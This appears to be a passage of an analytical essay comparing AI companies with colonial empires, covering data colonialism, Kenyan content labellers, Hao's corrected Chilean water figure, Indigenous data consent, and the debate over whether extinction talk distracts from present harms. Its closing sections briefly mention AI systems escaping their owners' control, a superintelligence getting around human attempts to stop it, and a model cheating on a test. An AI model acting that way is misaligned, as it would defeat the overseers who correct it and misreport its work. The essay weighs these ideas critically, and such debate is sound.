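Mohamed, Png and Isaac argued for this view in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Their argument came partly from inside the industry, since Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The journalist Karen Hao brought the view to a wider audience with *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI that also describes the labour, water and writing that AI companies use around the world.

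### Coloniality and data colonialism

Colonial powers took land, exploited labour and nature, and controlled conquered societies. Most direct colonial rule has ended, and decolonial theorists use the word coloniality for the patterns of power and knowledge that outlasted it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano looked for these patterns in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. For example, a former colony may elect its own government but still sell raw materials to the same buyers and teach its children in the colonizer's language.

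Mohamed and his co-authors look for such patterns in AI. They suggest that one could describe technology companies as a metropole, the centre of an empire, with consumers and civil society at its periphery. They also warn that using this model carelessly reduces real lives to crude pairs such as "the West and the rest".

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, proposed the narrower idea of data colonialism. In *Data Colonialism* (2019), they argue that companies make exploitation seem normal by continuously tracking people and profiting from the results, as empires once did by seizing territory. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they add that the methods and scale of dispossession have changed but the drive to acquire territory and resources for profit has not.

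British settlers treated Australia as if it belonged to nobody, which made it easier to take. Couldry thinks technology companies view whatever people have put online the same way. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, part of a series for the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, Hao similarly says that calling poorer countries "data rich" helps companies extract their data, minerals and labour.

According to *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, Couldry and Mejias use "data colonialism" to compare the function of colonialism then and now, including the way it made dispossession seem natural, and not as an analogy with earlier empires. Hao, by contrast, calls "empire" a metaphor. Her metaphor needs only relevant similarities, but someone who says that colonialism is continuing also has to show what connects the old kind with the new. Mohamed and colleagues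 point out one connection, which is that many of the people who label data for AI companies live in former colonies.

Hao's criteria, from an extract on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, are that empires seized resources that were not their own and exploited the labour of the people they subjugated. They justified this by claiming to be superior and by pointing to the threat from other empires.

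### Books, labels and elections

AI companies train their models on a great deal of writing and art without asking the people who made it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was legal but pirating them was not. Under that ruling, a company that buys one copy of a novel and trains a model on it owes the novelist nothing more.

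Companies also need people to sort examples for their models. Mophat Okinyi did this in Kenya for Sama, an outsourcing firm that OpenAI had hired to help build a filter against violent and sexual material. Workers read and categorized such material, some of it written on request by OpenAI's own models, so that the filter could learn to recognize it. Hendrix (2025) gives Okinyi's quota as 15,000 pieces of content a month in *Decolonizing the Future*, a podcast interview with Hao, who puts the pay at $2 an hour. Over 160 working hours, that is one item every 38 seconds, for about two cents each. Hao says the work broke Okinyi, and that his wife left and took his stepdaughter with her.

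Hao attributes the gap between this pay and the million-dollar packages of OpenAI's researchers to ideology alone. There is also an economic reason, since companies compete fiercely for a few researchers while many Kenyans need work. That explains the wage but doesn't make it fair, and it doesn't refute Mohamed and colleagues, who argue that colonial history helps explain why such workers are so poor and have such weak legal protection. They acknowledge that labelling work also brings income and flexible hours.

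Hao recalls that when she first reported the story, OpenAI told her the work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. She compares this with the British and French empires, which each claimed to bring progress to the people they ruled and to be morally better than their rivals. The comparison is fair but limited, because hospitals also justify unpleasant work by its purpose. OpenAI's filter did protect people from vile material, but building it harmed the people who had to read that material first.

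Mohamed and colleagues also object to companies that test products where the law is weakest, a practice known as ethics dumping. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that used personal data in political campaigns. They say it tested its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weak there, and intended to use them later in Britain and the United States. This account fits Nigeria better than Kenya, because the firm had already worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign before the Kenyan vote. Mohamed and colleagues make a stronger point when they ask why the firm's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies.

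### The water figure in "Empire of AI"

Hao's main example of the industry's use of natural resources was a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. According to Undark (2025), she wrote in the book that it could require more than a thousand times as much water as the local population consumed. She said much the same in the interview with Hendrix. Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organization in Washington, correctly challenged the number.

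Hao (2025) has explained that the error came from a Chilean government document, which gave the residents' water use in litres when the figures were really in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). Taken as litres, the figures work out to about 0.16 litres a day for each of the 88,000 residents, which is less than a glass. Taken as cubic metres, they work out to about 159 litres.

Google had told the Chilean government that the data centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second:

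169 litres × 31,536,000 seconds in a year ≈ 5.33 billion litres

The residents used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The first figure is 1.045 times that, so the data centre could have used slightly more water than all the residents together. The corrected sentence reflects this.

Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, gives a much lower ratio of about 0.22 and puts the data centre's share of the municipal water system at 3 per cent. If he and Hao use the same figure for the residents, he is assuming that the data centre would draw about a fifth of its permitted maximum. Hao kept the maximum because scientists don't agree on how much to subtract and companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for instance, asked the government of Aragon in Spain for 48 per cent more water for three existing data centres. Hao's new wording, "could use", is accurate, but a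 permitted maximum is a poor guide to a data centre's use in a normal year.

She also corrected her statement that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers had estimated how much it could withdraw. A power station that cools itself with river water and returns most of it withdraws far more than it consumes.

After the correction, Cerrillos is still a serious case. During a long drought, a foreign company asked for as much water as the residents used, from one of the few public sources in a country that had privatized most of its water. But these circumstances are unusual, so citing Cerrillos is open to the same charge of cherry-picking as citing Kokotajlo's conquerors. Bateman and Masley (2026), in *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, discuss Masley's wider claim that data centres do not use especially large amounts of resources.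 Hao, by contrast, told the Turkish news site Bianet that two-thirds of the data centres being built for AI are in areas short of water, according to a Bloomberg investigation. This is better evidence than a single site, but it shows only where data centres are, not how much of the local water they take.

The selection problem goes beyond water. Hao herself says that AI companies, like many other industries, outsource their dirtiest work. If clothing brands and mining companies also meet her criteria, "empire" describes large international businesses in general and does little to distinguish AI companies. Mohamed and colleagues might accept that, since they think coloniality is present throughout the world economy.

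### What Indigenous critics want

In Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*, from June 2026, two First Nations critics in Canada object mainly that nobody has consulted their people. Brian Ritchie, a member of the Chapleau Cree First Nation who founded the company kama.ai, has attended many summits with Indigenous leaders and says he has not seen Indigenous people take part in training AI. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University, says the reason is that consulting communities is slow and expensive, and American companies are afraid of falling behind Chinese ones.

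Sherbert adds that AI models miss many traditions because people pass them on by word of mouth, and that communities deliberately keep other knowledge private. A company that simply collected more Indigenous material might make fewer mistakes about Indigenous cultures, but it would be taking even more without permission. Letting each community decide what a model may learn would deal with both problems.

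Some organizations already treat data as a collective resource that needs collective consent. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a 2025 Noema essay by O'Sullivan, mentions the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand. Hao ends her book with a group of Māori who built their own AI models to preserve their language. She told Bianet that they first asked the community whether it wanted the models, then obtained informed consent for all the data. Anyone who wants to use the data must accept a legally binding licence.

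This example is hard to copy on a larger scale. The Māori group was dealing with one community, which could discuss the project and refuse it. No single body represents the people who wrote the billions of web pages used to train a commercial model, and many of them will never learn that a company used their work. That may be a reason to require licences or payment by law, but it also makes it easy for companies to treat the web as free.

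### O'Sullivan on the uses of superintelligence

James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, thinks that talk of superintelligence serves the people who run AI companies. His argument applies to any story in which AI is the conqueror, though he does not discuss Cortés. He claims that such talk draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers managed by software that directs and times their every movement. He also claims that it lets executives pose as "reluctant guardians" of humanity who need more money and less regulation because only they can be trusted to build something so dangerous.

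Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, for example, compare AI to conquistadors arriving on our shores. Mundie and Schmidt had helped to run companies that build AI, but the comparison makes AI seem like a foreign force that nobody sent. A reader who pictures the danger this way will think about how to respond to AI before asking who funded it.

O'Sullivan cites the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 as evidence that profit comes first. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. The episode supports O'Sullivan's view of who held power. But the board was able to dismiss Altman because OpenAI's founders had put a non-profit in charge for the sake of the mission, so the mission also gave the board some power over the chief executive,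 though not enough to keep him out.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares warnings about superintelligence with religious prophecies of the end of the world. In many of these prophecies a saviour arrives at the last moment, and in the AI version the saviour is the engineer who makes the machine safe. This supports O'Sullivan's point about guardians. Thelot also suggests that the resemblance makes the warnings less relevant to policy, but this argument is weaker because a warning that resembles prophecy can still be correct.

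Hao began her book thinking that most talk of utopia and apocalypse was marketing, but concluded that some of the people involved sincerely believe it and are terrified. She thinks politically skilled executives use those fears to ward off regulation.

This account fits people who warn about superintelligence while racing to build it, but it fits much less well those who want the companies to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence at all, and neither proposal would give Altman any new power.

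### Testing the distraction argument

Months before O'Sullivan's essay, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, had examined earlier versions of his claim about attention. They are mostly academic philosophers, though Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. They call it the Distraction Argument and write it out in steps. Talk of existential risk, by which they mean the risk of human extinction, supposedly has four effects:

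- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future dangers.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

According to the argument, if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

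Investment in generative AI did grow to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and that it also made people more worried about extinction. They grant that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that executives were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Against the claim about companies, they mention that Google quickly withdrew an image generator in February 2024 after it produced historically false and biased pictures. This shows that Google responds to embarrassing faults, but it is much weaker evidence about faults that customers never see, such as the conditions in which Okinyi worked.

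The argument about politicians depends partly on how one reads President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite it as evidence that leaders had not forgotten present harms, because it covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan acknowledges that the order mentioned civil rights and labour, but objects that it kept its strongest obligations for large models and future systems. Both descriptions are accurate, but the order's text doesn't show whether Biden would have imposed stronger duties on employers and police forces if nobody had been talking about extinction. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

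Swoboda and colleagues also mention California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. In September 2025, after their paper appeared, he signed a narrower law on such risks, so the state's legislators were evidently able to address both subjects.

Swoboda and colleagues then argue that attention is not always a fixed quantity, so more for one danger need not mean less for another. They cite figures showing that Google searches about AI ethics and funding for organizations in that field held steady or grew as people talked more about extinction. This is useful evidence against the idea that present harms were forgotten, but it doesn't show whether interest in them would have grown more without the talk of extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interest in present harms rose from 100 to 120 while interest in extinction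 soared. Talk of extinction was a distraction if interest in present harms would otherwise have risen to 150, and it helped if that interest would otherwise have stayed at 100.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. Removing racist material from training data might reduce bias but do little to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a limited budget might have to choose. Their conclusion is reasonable given the evidence they had, but it covers only half of O'Sullivan's complaint. They also argue that executives were powerful before anyone talked about extinction, and that scaring the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. Executives could still use the fear to justify power they already had. OpenAI invoked its mission in this way when it replied to Hao about the Kenyan workers, although that mission was to benefit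 humanity and OpenAI didn't mention extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues also consider an argument that seems to defend the critics' whole approach. If AI can threaten humanity only because people are greedy, careless or badly governed, then dealing with the people should be enough. They reply that independent researchers, none of them reckless, might together produce something dangerous. They add that if every such case counts as human failure, the claim becomes trivial, because people would still need to study how a takeover might happen to know which failures mattered. Someone who wants to hold AI companies responsible for a future disaster therefore also has a reason to study how it might happen.

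### Consent, violence and sovereignty

The conquerors of the Americas cared about the appearance of consent. From 1513 the Spanish Crown required them to read out a demand for submission, which they usually did in a language the listeners did not understand. Cortés later told his king that Montezuma had submitted freely. Consent varies more in the AI cases. Okinyi accepted a job, though he had few alternatives, while the novelists were not asked. People who click "agree" without reading a website's terms have consented only in a weak sense. But unlike people who refused the Spanish demand, those who decline are not threatened with war.

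The plainest difference between AI companies and colonial empires is violence, and Hao accepts this difference. In a 2025 talk reported in the University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us*, she said the new empires are "not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality" as the old. Whaanga's Stanford Humanities Center essay gives several common descriptions of colonization. One is invading and taking control by force, which AI companies do not do. Another is taking something over for your own use, which is close to what Hao describes.

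The missing violence doesn't matter if a critic wants to show that wealth flows from poor places to rich companies. But a critic who wants readers to feel about a data centre as they feel about the massacre at Cholula is claiming more than the facts support. The comparison may then also be unfair to the victims of conquest, as Kokotajlo's use of the Aztecs may be.

AI companies don't govern territory either. Google needed the Chilean government's permission to take water in Cerrillos, and residents could object. In 2024, after an environmental court told it to take climate change into account, Google said it would start over with an air-cooled design. A conquered people has much less power to refuse. Indigenous towns in colonial Mexico did sue Spanish settlers and sometimes won, but the courts belonged to the conqueror.

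Hao answers that companies can acquire sovereignty gradually. She tells Hendrix that the British East India Company began by trading, gained economic and then political influence in India, and eventually did as it liked, until the British state took over. This is a better historical match for a company than Cortés is. Hao exaggerates when she says it ruled for a couple of hundred years. It was founded in 1600, but it began to govern large territories only after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and it lost them to the Crown in 1858. By the early nineteenth century it had a private army of about 200,000 men. An AI company has influence with governments, but it has no army and collects no taxes.

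### Whether both comparisons could be true

AI companies could exploit people while also building a machine that later takes power from everyone. In a single chapter, Lobo describes underpaid data workers in Kenya and Colombia and the growing power of technology companies, and also fears that AI will subjugate all of humanity. He links the two by warning that some people might side with AI as La Malinche, Cortés's interpreter, sided with the Spaniards. She is a poor example of a collaborator because she was an enslaved young woman whom a defeated Maya community gave to Cortés. An AI executive more closely resembles the lords of Tlaxcala, who chose to ally with the Spaniards and expected to benefit.

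Sultan al-Salih is a closer parallel still. Anyone who watched him buying Mamluks in 1245 would have correctly seen a powerful man exploiting powerless boys, but his Mamluks later took the throne from his heir. Institutions can also escape the control of those who create them. Queen Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its charter, and by the 1770s Parliament was passing laws to bring it back under control.

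The two comparisons do conflict over who is in charge at a given moment. If AI systems keep doing what their owners want, the companies grow richer and stronger without an AI takeover, and Hao's version is the one to worry about. If the systems escape control, the companies are among the conquered. The evidence for each is also separate. Okinyi's wages and claims about Google's water use bear on Hao's comparison, while a model cheating on a test bears on whether future models would seek power.

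Critics who see AI companies as the colonizers and people who fear an AI takeover sometimes blame the same cause, the race to develop AI. Sherbert says that companies are racing China and so do not consult Indigenous communities. O'Sullivan complains that the same race rules out any pause, since each company can say that a less careful rival would get there first. People who fear a takeover make the same complaint.

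Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, beginning with the choice not to build it. They find the later chances unpromising because a superintelligence might get around them. The earlier chances depend on people at a few companies, and on whether anyone else can make them stop. Critics of the companies provide relevant evidence, which the image of AI as Cortés leaves out, about how those companies treat people who stand in their way. In Cerrillos, for example, it took years of protest and a court ruling to change the cooling system of one building.
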